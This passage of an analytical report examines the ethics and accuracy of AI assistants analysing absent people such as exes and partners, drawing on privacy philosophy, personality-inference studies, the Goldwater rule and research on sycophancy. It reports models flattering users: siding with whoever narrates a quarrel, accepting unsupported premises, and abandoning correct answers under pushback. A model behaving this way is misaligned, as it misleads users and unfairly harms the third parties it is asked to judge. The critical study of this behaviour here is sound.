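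Mainz defends the opposite view. His Inference Principle is that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. For example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys don't work, which Smith didn't realise he was revealing and would rather Tom didn't know. Mainz argues that Tom hasn't wronged Smith, because each step was unobjectionable and so the result is too. He cites Thomson's remark that "none of us has a right over any fact" that would stop others from knowing it. On this view, people can object to how others learned something about them, but they have no right over what others conclude from it.

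He also thinks that Rumbold and Wilson's view has absurd consequences. Suppose Jones wants to keep his politics private, but his neighbour knows that owners of Jones's model of pickup truck nearly always vote Republican, and can't help applying what he knows. On their view, the neighbour would have some duty to look away when Jones drives up, and to cover his ears when Jones talks about the engine.

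This is a good objection to policing what people notice. It is weaker against a typed request, because asking an assistant to search three years of messages for signs of depression is deliberate. The user can never offer Rumbold and Wilson's excuse for ordinary inference, that one couldn't help it. Mainz also appeals to the common view that having a thought violates no one's rights, but an analysis on a screen is a document that someone requested. He does extend his principle to inferences by machines, but it then depends on the claim that innocent steps can't add up to a wrong. Nissenbaum's shopping trolley is a counterexample. Ten people who each glance into it on ten different days have done nothing wrong, but one party who records its contents every time has learned a good deal about how the shopper lives.

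The principle doesn't settle request 2 either. It covers only information that someone obtained legitimately, and Mainz takes no position on what that requires. The girlfriend obtained the text legitimately, but the five parameters were supposed to determine whether the company did too. Mainz also allows that someone who draws facts out of a person to make an inference the person can't foresee may have obtained those facts by deception. An example would be a user who keeps an ex talking to get more messages to upload.

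A third approach is to let people draw inferences but expect them to justify their conclusions. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) proposes a right against "high risk" inferences, which are drawn by big data analytics and either damage privacy or reputation or are hard to verify. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researchers call for changes to data protection law*, Mittelstadt says that such techniques "increasingly sever the link between our behaviours and how others perceive us." Under the proposed right, an organisation would have to show in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether its methods are reliable. The person concerned could then challenge the result. The proposal is a reform of data protection law aimed at institutions, such as lenders who judge applicants by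 their Facebook data.

The proposal suits the manager in request 6, who has power over the employee and ought to be able to defend a profile of him. It is a poor fit for a private question about an ex, because she can't challenge an answer she doesn't know about, and people don't normally have to explain to former partners how they reached their conclusions about them. It is still reasonable for the assistant to apply the three tests to itself before it answers.

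### What models can infer from ordinary writing

These arguments would matter less if people could protect themselves by watching what they say. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers attributes such as age, income and occupation by combining small clues from a person's everyday posts. It was right 86.7% of the time on one benchmark and 84.6% on another. These attributes are mostly checkable facts, so the results don't show that a model can read a personality, but they do show how little a person needs to state outright for a model to infer such facts.

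Writers can reveal private facts even when they try to be discreet. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the private details of invented users and had them answer routine messages on the users' behalf. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named a sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases. But another model that saw only the incoming message and the reply could often guess the fact, for example from a request for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. With three guesses per reply and five replies per case, the leak rate was 16% to 25% after subtracting the rate for users with no such secret. The secrets belonged to the users, but a boyfriend who texts without considering that someone else might read his messages is presumably less careful than a model instructed to protect privacy.

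This limits what an assistant can achieve by removing names. Taking the boyfriend's name out of a text may protect him from the company, but his girlfriend still learns the conclusion about him because she knows whose text it is.

How people feel about such inferences is a separate matter, and the evidence is more mixed than talk of privacy threats suggests. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them from their own chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences and found most of them interesting, with an average comfort of about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising. Intrusive inferences they had expected averaged 3.17. One woman, on reading that she might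 be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't say the inference was wrong, but she was disturbed that the system could draw it from what she had typed.

Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate but judged 23 of those not worth the system knowing. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences (2.58) than with the platform using them (3.75). One explained that he had chosen to use the platform and accepted the trade-off.

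A third party hasn't made that choice and can't correct the model's conclusions. The participants saw those conclusions and could dispute them, as one did when the model had treated a single request as a habit. Nobody has run the same study on people who learn what a partner's assistant has inferred about them, but they would probably be less relaxed. The closest evidence comes from *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 60 people about strangers looking into someone's life. Respondents rated the invasion as worse when the stranger inferred unstated facts than when he only looked facts up, and worse still when he combined several sources. However, they disagreed widely on whether investigating public information was an invasion at all.

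Researchers have paid little attention to any of this. Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with protecting conversations from direct leaks. They classify the victim of inference as a bystander and the person who learns the result as a malicious user, which leaves out the user who loves the bystander and wants to know what that person meant.

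### Information that belongs to two people

Much of the information about the boyfriend is also about his girlfriend, so she has a stake in it too. In *Boundaries of Privacy* (2002), the communication scholar Sandra Petronio describes how people manage private information as though they owned it. When a man tells his girlfriend a secret, she becomes a co-owner, and the two work out, often without saying so, who else may know. Petronio calls it boundary turbulence when these rules fail, as when a sister repeats something she didn't know was confidential. Some information, such as what happened in a couple's quarrel, has two owners from the start.

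This theory describes how people behave, which doesn't show that they are right to behave that way. But co-ownership explains why the interviewee who said "it's also their texts" had a point, and why that point isn't decisive, since the texts are hers too. A co-owner of a house may live in it without asking permission, but she may not sell it on her own. By analogy, a woman may think hard about a quarrel with her partner, with help if she likes, but she needs a better reason to share her conclusions with others. The analogy gives her less freedom with things that were his alone before he told her. If he once described how his father beat him, that secret doesn't come to belong to them both just because it would help explain his temper.

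Her own claim rests on more than curiosity, because people make sense of their lives largely by making sense of others. A woman who may not interpret her husband can't give an account of her marriage. *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), by the philosopher Miranda Fricker, tells the story of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no name for what had happened and could only cite personal reasons, and the authorities turned her down. Wood and other women compared their experiences and settled on the term "sexual harassment". They did this by interpreting the behaviour of men who hadn't agreed to be analysed and would surely have objected. If they had analysed only their own feelings, they might have gone on thinking that the problem was theirs.

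In Fricker's example, Wood needed a name for the professor's conduct, not an explanation of his psychology. Similarly, in request 5, whether a partner's control of the money and the phone amounts to abuse is a question about what he does, and the user's claim to an answer is strongest on that question. She also has a claim to know why he does it, but it is weaker and has to be weighed against more of what he might reasonably keep to himself.

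### Explaining people and handling them

A user who violates nobody's privacy may still treat someone badly in thought. P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the usual starting point, contrasts two attitudes to other people. In the participant attitude, we deal with someone as a party to a relationship, so we are grateful for his kindness, resent his slights, argue with him and forgive him. In the objective attitude, we see him as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We may be gentle with him, fear him or pity him, but we don't resent him, and there is no point in reasoning with him.

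An assistant could easily encourage the second attitude. For example, a man tells his girlfriend he is hurt that she forgot his birthday. She asks an assistant about it, and it answers that he has an anxious attachment style, that reassurance will calm him, and that she should wait an hour before replying. This might be true, and the advice might work, but she has treated his complaint as a symptom instead of responding to it.

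Strawson's treatment of excuses suggests that explanation in itself isn't the problem. Some excuses, such as "he didn't realise", leave the person fully answerable and only correct our view of what he did. Others, such as "he has been under great strain", treat him as not quite himself for the time being. A third kind concerns the agent himself, such as that he is a small child or severely deranged, and only this kind leads us to take the objective attitude more or less completely. Assistants give explanations of every kind. "He may not have seen your message" and "he may be worried about his job" make the boyfriend easier to relate to, while "He is a narcissist, and narcissists can't empathise" treats him as someone who can't be reasoned with.

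Psychological understanding can increase sympathy, as when an assistant's reading of Richard's parents made him more willing to talk to them. A rule against analysing other people would block such readings along with the dismissive ones. Another objection to the rule is that, as Strawson says plainly, we can sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, as a refuge from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity. The woman whose partner controls her phone may have spent years trying to reason with him. Learning to predict him is probably more sensible, and it is difficult to see what respect she still owes him that would forbid it.

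Permanently taking the objective attitude towards somebody who is still trying to talk seems disrespectful. Whether it is depends more on the relationship and the kind of explanation than on whether the person agreed to it. If the girlfriend who manages her boyfriend wrongs him, she does so by no longer listening, and a friend or a self-help book could also have led her to stop.

### Beliefs that wrong

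In *Doxastic Wronging*, the philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue, more boldly, that a belief can wrong a person by itself, apart from how the believer arrived at it or acts on it. In their main example, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months goes to a reception and doesn't drink, but someone spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells it, and he can see in her face that she thinks he has relapsed. She hasn't said anything or treated him badly, but he is still hurt, and it would be natural for her to apologise for having thought it.

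If they are right, the ex in the opening example could have a complaint about a conclusion that nobody passed on. Schroeder argues in *When Beliefs Wrong* (2018) that a belief wrongs someone when it falsely diminishes them, as the wife's belief does her husband. On this view, a true belief that a partner is cruel would wrong nobody, and neither would a mistaken belief that he is kind. Basu's concern is wider, and includes cases in which someone relies on a sound statistic to form a belief about an individual. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his Washington club when a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Basu thinks she wronged him even though her guess was a likely one, since nearly all the other Black men in the building were staff.

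The obvious objection is that people should believe what the evidence supports. The wife smelled wine, and it would be odd to say she should have believed otherwise for her husband's sake. People also can't choose their beliefs as they choose their actions. Mainz calls the view that a belief can wrong someone perhaps controversial and reports that most theorists reject the idea that a belief can violate a right. Critics can also usually attribute the wrong to something other than the belief itself. Perhaps the wife was too ready to think the worst, or should have asked before making up her mind, in which case she would owe an apology for her haste.

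Basu and Schroeder can partly accept the first point. Many philosophers sympathetic to their view argue that a person needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher, so the smell of wine justifies the wife in asking a question but not yet in drawing a conclusion. On this version, nobody has to believe against the evidence. But it differs very little in practice from the critics' own view, since on both the wife should wait and ask.

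In *The Idea of Perfection* (1964), Iris Murdoch describes a case where the belief stays hidden. A woman thinks her son has married beneath him and finds his wife noisy and juvenile, but always behaves beautifully towards her. In time she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch allows us to suppose that the daughter-in-law has emigrated or died, so nothing outward can change. The mother-in-law has plainly done something worthwhile, but it is less clear that she was wronging her daughter-in-law before. One can accept that private thoughts are open to moral criticism without accepting that the person they concern has a right against them.

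The practical implications for an assistant are the same on either view. Whether or not an assistant has beliefs, its users do, and it gives them reasons for those beliefs. If it tells a woman, based only on her account, that her ex is probably a narcissist, it encourages the kind of belief that Schroeder thinks wrongs people and his critics think is careless. Saying instead that her ex's behaviour sounds hurtful and that several explanations are possible makes it easier for her to reconsider. If Schroeder is right that only false beliefs wrong people, much of the complaint about respect is a complaint about accuracy.

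### The objective view of oneself

People can also take the objective attitude to themselves, and much self-directed analysis encourages it. A user who uploads a journal and asks what patterns hold her back is asking to see herself from outside, which may do her good. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study compared the inferences to "a lens or a prism back into my own life" and said that he had missed much of it when reading his own logs.

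An example of Sartre's, which the philosopher Richard Moran uses in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), shows the danger of predicting one's own choices instead of making them. A gambler has resolved to stop. Back at the table, he considers his resolution as a fact about his psychology and wonders whether it will hold. His record gives him good reason to doubt it. But whether he gambles tonight is for him to decide, and by treating it as a matter of prediction he has already half given up. A user who learns that she has an avoidant attachment style can do the same. "I withdraw when people get close" may be accurate and help her start to change, or she may say it to her boyfriend instead of apologising.

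In the second case he bears the consequences, although the analysis was entirely of her and she consented to it. Strawson thought that psychoanalysts could suspend their ordinary reactions to a patient without disrespect because the aim was to make the suspension unnecessary. The same test applies to people who analyse themselves, and they can pass it more easily. A woman who reads that she always withdraws can stay in the room and prove the description wrong, but her ex can't do that with a description he has never seen.

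## How accurate an analysis of an absent person can be

People can't correct an analysis of themselves that they never see. If an assistant tells a user that she avoids arguments because she is afraid of being left, she can reply that she avoids them because her father used to throw plates. If the assistant analyzes her ex, he can't reply. The assistant knows only her version of what he did and can't tell what she left out. This is another reason to treat the two kinds of analysis differently, and it doesn't depend on anyone's rights. If an analysis of an absent person rests on worse evidence, an assistant should be less confident in it. Psychiatry's rule against diagnosing people without examining them is based partly on the same reasoning.

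The argument assumes that an analysis is more accurate when the person analysed can take part in it. Psychologists have tested a similar idea by asking who judges a person most accurately.

### Who knows a person best

Most people believe they know themselves better than anyone else does. Vazire and Mehl documented the strength of this belief and then tested it in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008). They compared people's daily behaviour with their own ratings of it and with ratings by others who knew them. Neither set of ratings was consistently more accurate, and each predicted some behaviour that the other missed.

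Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) proposes that whether people or those around them judge a trait more accurately depends on how easily others can observe it and how good or bad it is to have. People should judge themselves best on traits that are hard for others to observe, such as neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low. Others should do better on highly desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves well. Vazire tested this on 165 people, who rated themselves, received ratings from friends and strangers, and then completed behavioural tests that served as an independent measure. People were the best judges of their own neuroticism, and their friends were the best judges of their intellect. All the judges did about equally well on extraversion, which is easy to observe.

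People misjudge themselves on desirable traits, and not only out of vanity. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so their self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Close friends and relatives often rated people more generously than those people rated themselves, but they gave higher ratings to people who really were more intelligent. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), she attributes the problem to strong motives that can inflate or deflate a person's self-image. Vazire and Carlson add that some blind spots come from a lack of information, and conclude that a complete picture of someone requires both that person's view and other people's.

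Analysis of the user is not automatically more accurate than analysis of an absent person. A user who uploads her journal and asks what holds her back knows her fears well but is a poor judge of her talents. How much an assistant loses by not hearing from an absent person also depends on the question. He is the best source on whether he is depressed or what he meant by a remark. If the user asks whether her ex is a narcissist, though, the ex may be the worst source, because it is hard to see such an unflattering trait in oneself.

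When a user corrects an analysis of herself, she can make it less accurate as well as more accurate. If the assistant says that she talks over people and she denies it, she is denying the kind of trait that people rate least accurately in themselves. The assistant may give way anyway. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that adding "Are you sure?" can make a model reverse a correct answer.

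This research shows that an outsider's view can be accurate, which is enough to refute a general rule that only the person concerned can say what they are like. It doesn't show that a user is a good judge of her ex, particularly in the week after a break-up. The friends in Vazire's study had no quarrel with the people they rated, and several friends rated each person, so one friend's grudge or blind spot had less influence. An assistant hears from only one informant, who is often hurt.

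### What a model can tell from someone's writing

Sometimes the assistant has the other person's own words, as when a girlfriend pastes in a text or a manager uploads an employee's messages. To test how much a model can infer from such material, researchers usually give it a person's writing and ask it to score the person on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then calculate the correlation between the model's scores and the person's scores on a questionnaire, which is 0 if the two sets are unrelated and 1 if they line up perfectly.

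The best-known early results date from 2024. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Peters and Matz found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer the Big Five from Facebook posts with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. Cao and Kosinski reported the same year that GPT-4's ratings of public figures agreed closely with those of human raters. However, the model had presumably read a great deal about those figures in training, and a private person, such as a user's ex-boyfriend, has no comparable public record. The close agreement may also reflect the figures' reputations rather than their actual personalities.

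Later studies with better material have not improved much on the Facebook results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and DeepSeek on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The models were consistent when they scored the same interview again, but their scores never correlated above 0.27 with people's own answers to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Among the studies reviewed in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), the highest average correlation was about 0.45, in an experiment where the chatbot's conversation was designed to assess personality. A chatbot acting as an ordinary assistant did worst in that experiment. Another study in the review found mostly null or negative results.

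These numbers could understate what models can do. They measure agreement with what people say about themselves, and if Vazire is right, self-reports are a poor measure of the more flattering and unflattering traits. A model that disagrees with someone about how agreeable they are may be correct. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may analyze the same interviews better, although no model can recover information that a text doesn't contain.

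For request 3, though, the numbers probably overstate the accuracy, because in all of these studies the model read words that the person had written or spoken. A user who asks about an ex usually describes the ex from memory, and an experiment on Facebook posts doesn't measure how accurate an analysis of that description would be.

A correlation of 0.3 is also much less useful for judging one person than for sorting thousands. Suppose the model's scores and people's true scores both follow a bell curve. If the model rates one stranger as more anxious than another, it has them in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At a correlation of 0.45, the figure is about 65%. If the model rates a man as more anxious than five people in six, there is still about a 38% chance that he is less anxious than average.

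An advertiser can profit from odds like these when matching advertisements to the predicted personalities of a million people, because each error matters little. But a woman asking about her boyfriend needs to know whether the model is right about him, and its own confidence is little help. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* describes a study by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT's inferences from written text had correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40 with people's traits, and its confidence scores were a poor guide to which inferences were accurate.

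### When one person tells the story

The problems of a one-sided account and a sycophantic model compound each other. The user chooses what to report, usually without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, he may remember that his ex forgot his birthday but not that he had cancelled their holiday. The model then receives a story in which she behaves badly for no reason, and it tends to produce agreement rather than questions about what is missing. He mistakes this clearer version of his own opinion for an independent assessment.

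*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) tested how often models side with whoever is talking, using posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the readers had voted not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each conflict from the other party's point of view. They then asked 11 models to judge both versions. On average, in 48% of the conflicts, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

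The researchers call this moral sycophancy. It is one form of social sycophancy, their term for a model protecting the user's self-image even if the user has made no factual claim to agree with. Accepting a doubtful premise is another form, and it matters more for psychological analysis. Cheng and colleagues collected 3,777 statements with unsupported assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and the models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. One person wrote, "I feel like I have a psycho girlfriend lol." A Qwen model replied that the writer might be experiencing "some concerning behaviors" from her. GPT-5 suggested looking at specific behaviour instead of labels and asked what had been happening.

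Newer models still do this. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of the paired stories to four models in spring 2026. They tested each model through both its developer interface and its public app or website.

| Model | Cleared both parties, developer interface | Cleared both parties, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
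| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models were considerably worse in the consumer version, the one people use to ask about their exes. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, but their experiment couldn't identify the cause, and DeepSeek did better in its consumer version. Most research uses the developer interface, so it may underestimate how much the models agree with ordinary users.

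The figures for clearing both parties are more reliable than most figures on sycophancy because the models could answer only with one of two labels, which can be counted directly. Researchers measure subtler forms of sycophancy by having GPT-4o classify the answers as sycophantic or not. Cheng and colleagues found that it agreed well with human annotators, but Klem and Peters found much weaker agreement. Where Klem and Peters's two annotators agreed with each other, they judged that about 30% of answers had accepted the user's framing, while GPT-4o's figure was 52%. The 86% may therefore well be too high.

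GPT-4o wrote half of the paired stories, which is a weakness. If a retelling makes the guilty party sound better than he was, a model that clears him may be judging the text fairly. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, audited the retold stories and also found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. But people also make themselves sound better when they describe their own quarrels. Even an impartial judge who heard each party alone might clear both, because each would have left out their own worst behaviour. Training a model not to flatter would therefore solve only part of the problem.

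### What agreement does to the person asking

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how sycophantic answers affect people. They first compared 11 models with human advisers on 11,587 prompts and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

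They then ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points on being right and 1 to 1.5 points on making repairs. Participants also wrote messages to the other person, and 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

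The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. That matters most for an absent third party, who depends on the assistant to raise their side. Participants still thought the approving replies were better, and often described the chatbot that gave them as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce its effect on them.

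Strictly speaking, these participants were asking about their own conduct, so the experiments show that sycophancy distorts judgements about the person asking. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to shout gets a flattering answer about herself. If she asks why her husband provoked her, the same tendency produces an unflattering answer about him. Sycophancy makes both answers less accurate, but the mistake in the second falls on her husband rather than on her.

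In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the researcher Ben Tappin makes a different criticism of the *Science* paper. He argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what people would have done otherwise. The human answers in the comparison came from Reddit and advice columnists, but Tappin argues that most people would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might flatter them even more. The other chatbot in the experiments was not neutral either. In one experiment, it was instructed to view the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the measured difference could therefore come from people softening under criticism rather than from flattery hardening them.

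Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval. Neutral chatbots can be built, though. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two of its studies added a third chatbot that challenged the user's views. All three had the same instructions about tone, which makes it easier to separate the effects of agreement from those of friendliness.

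Tappin's objection succeeds against the claim that chatbots leave people's relationships worse off than they would have been, but it has less force on accuracy. If a model's answers clear whoever tells the story, they are weak evidence about what happened, however biased the user's sister might have been. Unlike the chatbot, the sister has probably met the husband, and the user, knowing she is loyal, can discount what she says. People seem less inclined to discount a chatbot. In one of the *Science* experiments, participants who thought their adviser was more objective were more affected by its flattery.

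### Changing who tells the story

If the problem is that models side with the narrator, users might get better answers by describing the quarrel as though it had happened to someone else. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It gave seven models multiple-choice factual questions along with a wrong opinion, phrased either as the user's own ("I believe") or as someone else's ("They believe"). All seven agreed with the wrong answer more often when it was phrased in the first person, by 13.6% on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference, so the models were apparently reacting to the user having an opinion rather than to any reason to think it correct.

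Most quarrels, unlike questions of fact, have no right answer. In Yuan and colleagues' ambiguous situations, models agreed less often with a detached narrator, most clearly in stories about teachers and students, where agreement fell from four responses in nine to none. But the models were then more likely to replace the narrator's reading with an equally confident one of their own, which happened in 6 of 36 third-person responses and 3 of 36 first-person ones. Across the whole experiment, only 9 of 72 responses left the situation as uncertain as it was. Many of the others used words like "maybe" while steering the reader to one conclusion. Changing the wording seems to affect which interpretation the model chooses more than how readily it chooses one. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote prompts in the third person for *ELEPHANT*, with mixed results.

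Telling the model to be impartial may not help either. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) studied whether a model can disregard something it has read. They asked models to make decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and measured how far the answers moved when the prompt mentioned the applicant's race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers moved by an average of 3.85 in log-odds. When they asked it to answer as it would have without knowing those details, the average difference from its answers without them rose to 9.24, which shows that the model was bad at predicting its own decisions.

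Models were less biased when they could consult a fresh copy of themselves that had never seen the biasing information. In the tests of sycophancy, that information was the user's own position, and seeing the copy's answer greatly reduced sycophancy, although the models sometimes overruled the copy in the user's favour. An assistant asked about a quarrel could similarly give a fresh copy of itself an account of what A and B did, without saying which of them was the user.

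Having a fresh copy of the model read the account would deal with the model's bias towards the user, but not with the user's choice of facts. If the account says that B "exploded over nothing", the fresh copy will read the same claim. The only remedy is to get the missing facts from the user or from someone else.

Continuing a conversation doesn't by itself give an assistant more evidence about an absent person. *Reading Too Much Into It?* asked eight models to explain 604 ambiguous episodes, then asked three more times for a shorter or clearer answer without adding any information. It scored each answer on how favourable it was to the narrator and how certain it sounded, from 0 (even-handed) to 100 (fully favourable and certain). The average rose from 3.8 to 17.7 over the conversation, and from 5.2 to 23.4 when the narrator had mentioned social anxiety. Models that received the last question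 without the earlier exchange gave less certain answers, so the conversation itself seems to have produced some of the certainty.

These conversations were scripted, the episodes were synthetic, and a single model did the scoring, so the size of the effect with real users is unknown. Still, someone who can't stop thinking about a break-up is likely to ask the same question repeatedly, and each new answer may feel like further confirmation.

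### "Is my ex a narcissist?" in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little a description can establish, even before anyone flatters anyone. The figures in this example are illustrative and not estimates from research. A man writes that his ex was self-absorbed, couldn't bear criticism and never apologised, and asks whether she is a narcissist in the clinical sense. Suppose that 2% of people have narcissistic personality disorder, that the description would fit 90% of those who have it, and that it would also fit 30% of those who don't, since many people are selfish and defensive when a relationship is ending. The probability that she has the disorder is then:

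(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.30) = 0.018 / 0.312 ≈ 5.8%

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 exes have the disorder. The description fits 18 of them, but it also fits 294 of the other 980. So of the 312 women who match the description, 18 have the disorder.

That assumes the man describes her fairly. If he leaves out the times she apologised and the things she was criticising him for, his story becomes more damning but is weaker evidence, because it fits many more women without the disorder. Suppose these omissions raise the share of those women who fit the description from 30% to 60%. It then fits 588 women without the disorder and the same 18 with it, and the probability that she has it falls to about 3%.

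| Type of account | Fits, with the disorder | Fits, without it | Probability of the disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 18 of 20 | 294 of 980 | 5.8% |
| Selective | 18 of 20 | 588 of 980 | 3.0% |

A starting figure above 2% is reasonable, because people ask this question about exes who behaved badly. But raising it to 10% still gives only a 25% probability of the disorder on the fair account and 14% on the selective one. The starting figure would have to be 25% for the disorder to be as likely as not on the fair account.

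Suppose the assistant replies that she does sound like a narcissist. It knows nothing about her beyond what the man wrote, so its agreement should not change his estimate. If he treats it as an independent opinion, as informative as his own fair description, he will count the same evidence twice, and his estimate will rise from 5.8% to about 15.5%. Asking again tomorrow and counting that answer too would raise it further. A sycophantic answer therefore compounds the error from a one-sided account, because it makes him more confident in evidence that his selection had already made weaker than it looked.

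The assistant could instead ask him what she would say went wrong, and whether she ever admitted a mistake. Suppose his answers undo the effect of the selective telling, so that the fuller account fits only 30% of women without the disorder but still fits the same 18 who have it. Of the 606 women who matched the selective story, 294, or nearly half, no longer match, and none of those has the disorder. For the 312 who still match, the probability returns to 5.8%, which is too low to justify diagnosing any of them.

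Asking the man real questions would help less than this, because he may leave something out again for the same reason he did before. Hearing from his ex would better establish what happened between them. It might not settle whether she is a narcissist, because people judge themselves badly on such traits. Her friends could be more useful on that question than either of them.

The arithmetic applies to the label, not to what she did. If the man says that she went through his phone at night, he may be lying or mistaken, but he is reporting an event he was in a position to know about. The assistant can tell him, without any statistics on personality disorders, that this would be a serious breach of trust if it happened as he describes. "She is a narcissist" would probably be wrong even if his whole account were true.

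## What psychiatrists and therapists may say about people they have not examined

Since 1973, American psychiatrists have had a written rule against diagnosing public figures they haven't examined. It doesn't bind anyone else, but it is the best-known professional norm on the subject. Therapists have less well-known norms for a situation much closer to an AI assistant's, in which a client complains about a husband who isn't there.

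### How the Goldwater rule came about

In July 1964, a week after the Republicans nominated Senator Barry Goldwater for president, *Fact* magazine wrote to 12,356 psychiatrists to ask whether he was psychologically fit for the office. According to *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016), 2,417 replied, of whom 1,189 said he was unfit, 657 said he was fit and 571 said they didn't know enough about him. The magazine announced on its cover that 1,189 psychiatrists considered him unfit, which was fewer than one in ten of those it had written to.

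The magazine printed 38 pages of the psychiatrists' comments. Some called Goldwater "paranoid", an "anal character" or a "dangerous lunatic", while others defended him or objected to the survey. A letter headed *Goldwater Rule* describes how Hubert Miller, a Detroit psychiatrist, replied that he would report on the senator's mental state if the magazine sent Goldwater's written authorisation and arranged an appointment.

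The American Psychiatric Association had warned the editors that it would disavow the survey, and its president called the results "a hodge-podge of the personal political opinions of selected psychiatrists". Goldwater sued for libel, and a federal jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1969, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1970. Two justices dissented because they thought the First Amendment protected anything printed about public affairs.

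In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association put the Goldwater rule into its first code of ethics, as Section 7.3. A psychiatrist who is asked about a public figure may explain psychiatric issues in general, but she may give a professional opinion of that person only if she has examined them and has "proper authorization for such a statement". Miller had set the same two conditions.

The association's ethics committee widened the rule in March 2017, soon after Donald Trump first took office. According to Psychiatric Times, the committee said the rule "applies to all professional opinions offered by psychiatrists, not just diagnoses". A comment on someone's mood, behaviour or speech now falls under the rule if it draws on psychiatric training.

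The rule is limited in both scope and enforcement. Rebecca Brendel, a consultant to the committee, said that it doesn't apply to non-members or other groups (*Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent*, Psychiatric News, 2017). The psychoanalytic association held that a member who seemed to diagnose a public figure would be acting unprofessionally but not violating its ethics. In 2017, Becker's Hospital Review, citing the news site STAT, reported that the psychiatric association had never penalised a member for breaking the rule.

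Psychiatrists still disagree about what they may say about people they have not examined. On 30 April 2026, a group of 36 physicians and other mental health experts called for President Trump's lawful removal from office on medical grounds, in a statement they describe as medical and not political. IPPNW's *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026) reproduces the statement. In September the psychiatrist Bandy Lee accused the association of silencing experts. In *The Unrecognized Psychiatric Plague*, Lee (2026) makes the untestable claim that Trump would otherwise "certainly" have lost office early in his first term.

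### Consent, reputation and accuracy

Defenders of the rule raise concerns about the public figure's consent, the public's trust in psychiatry and the accuracy of the diagnosis. These concerns apply very differently when a woman at home asks an assistant about her ex.

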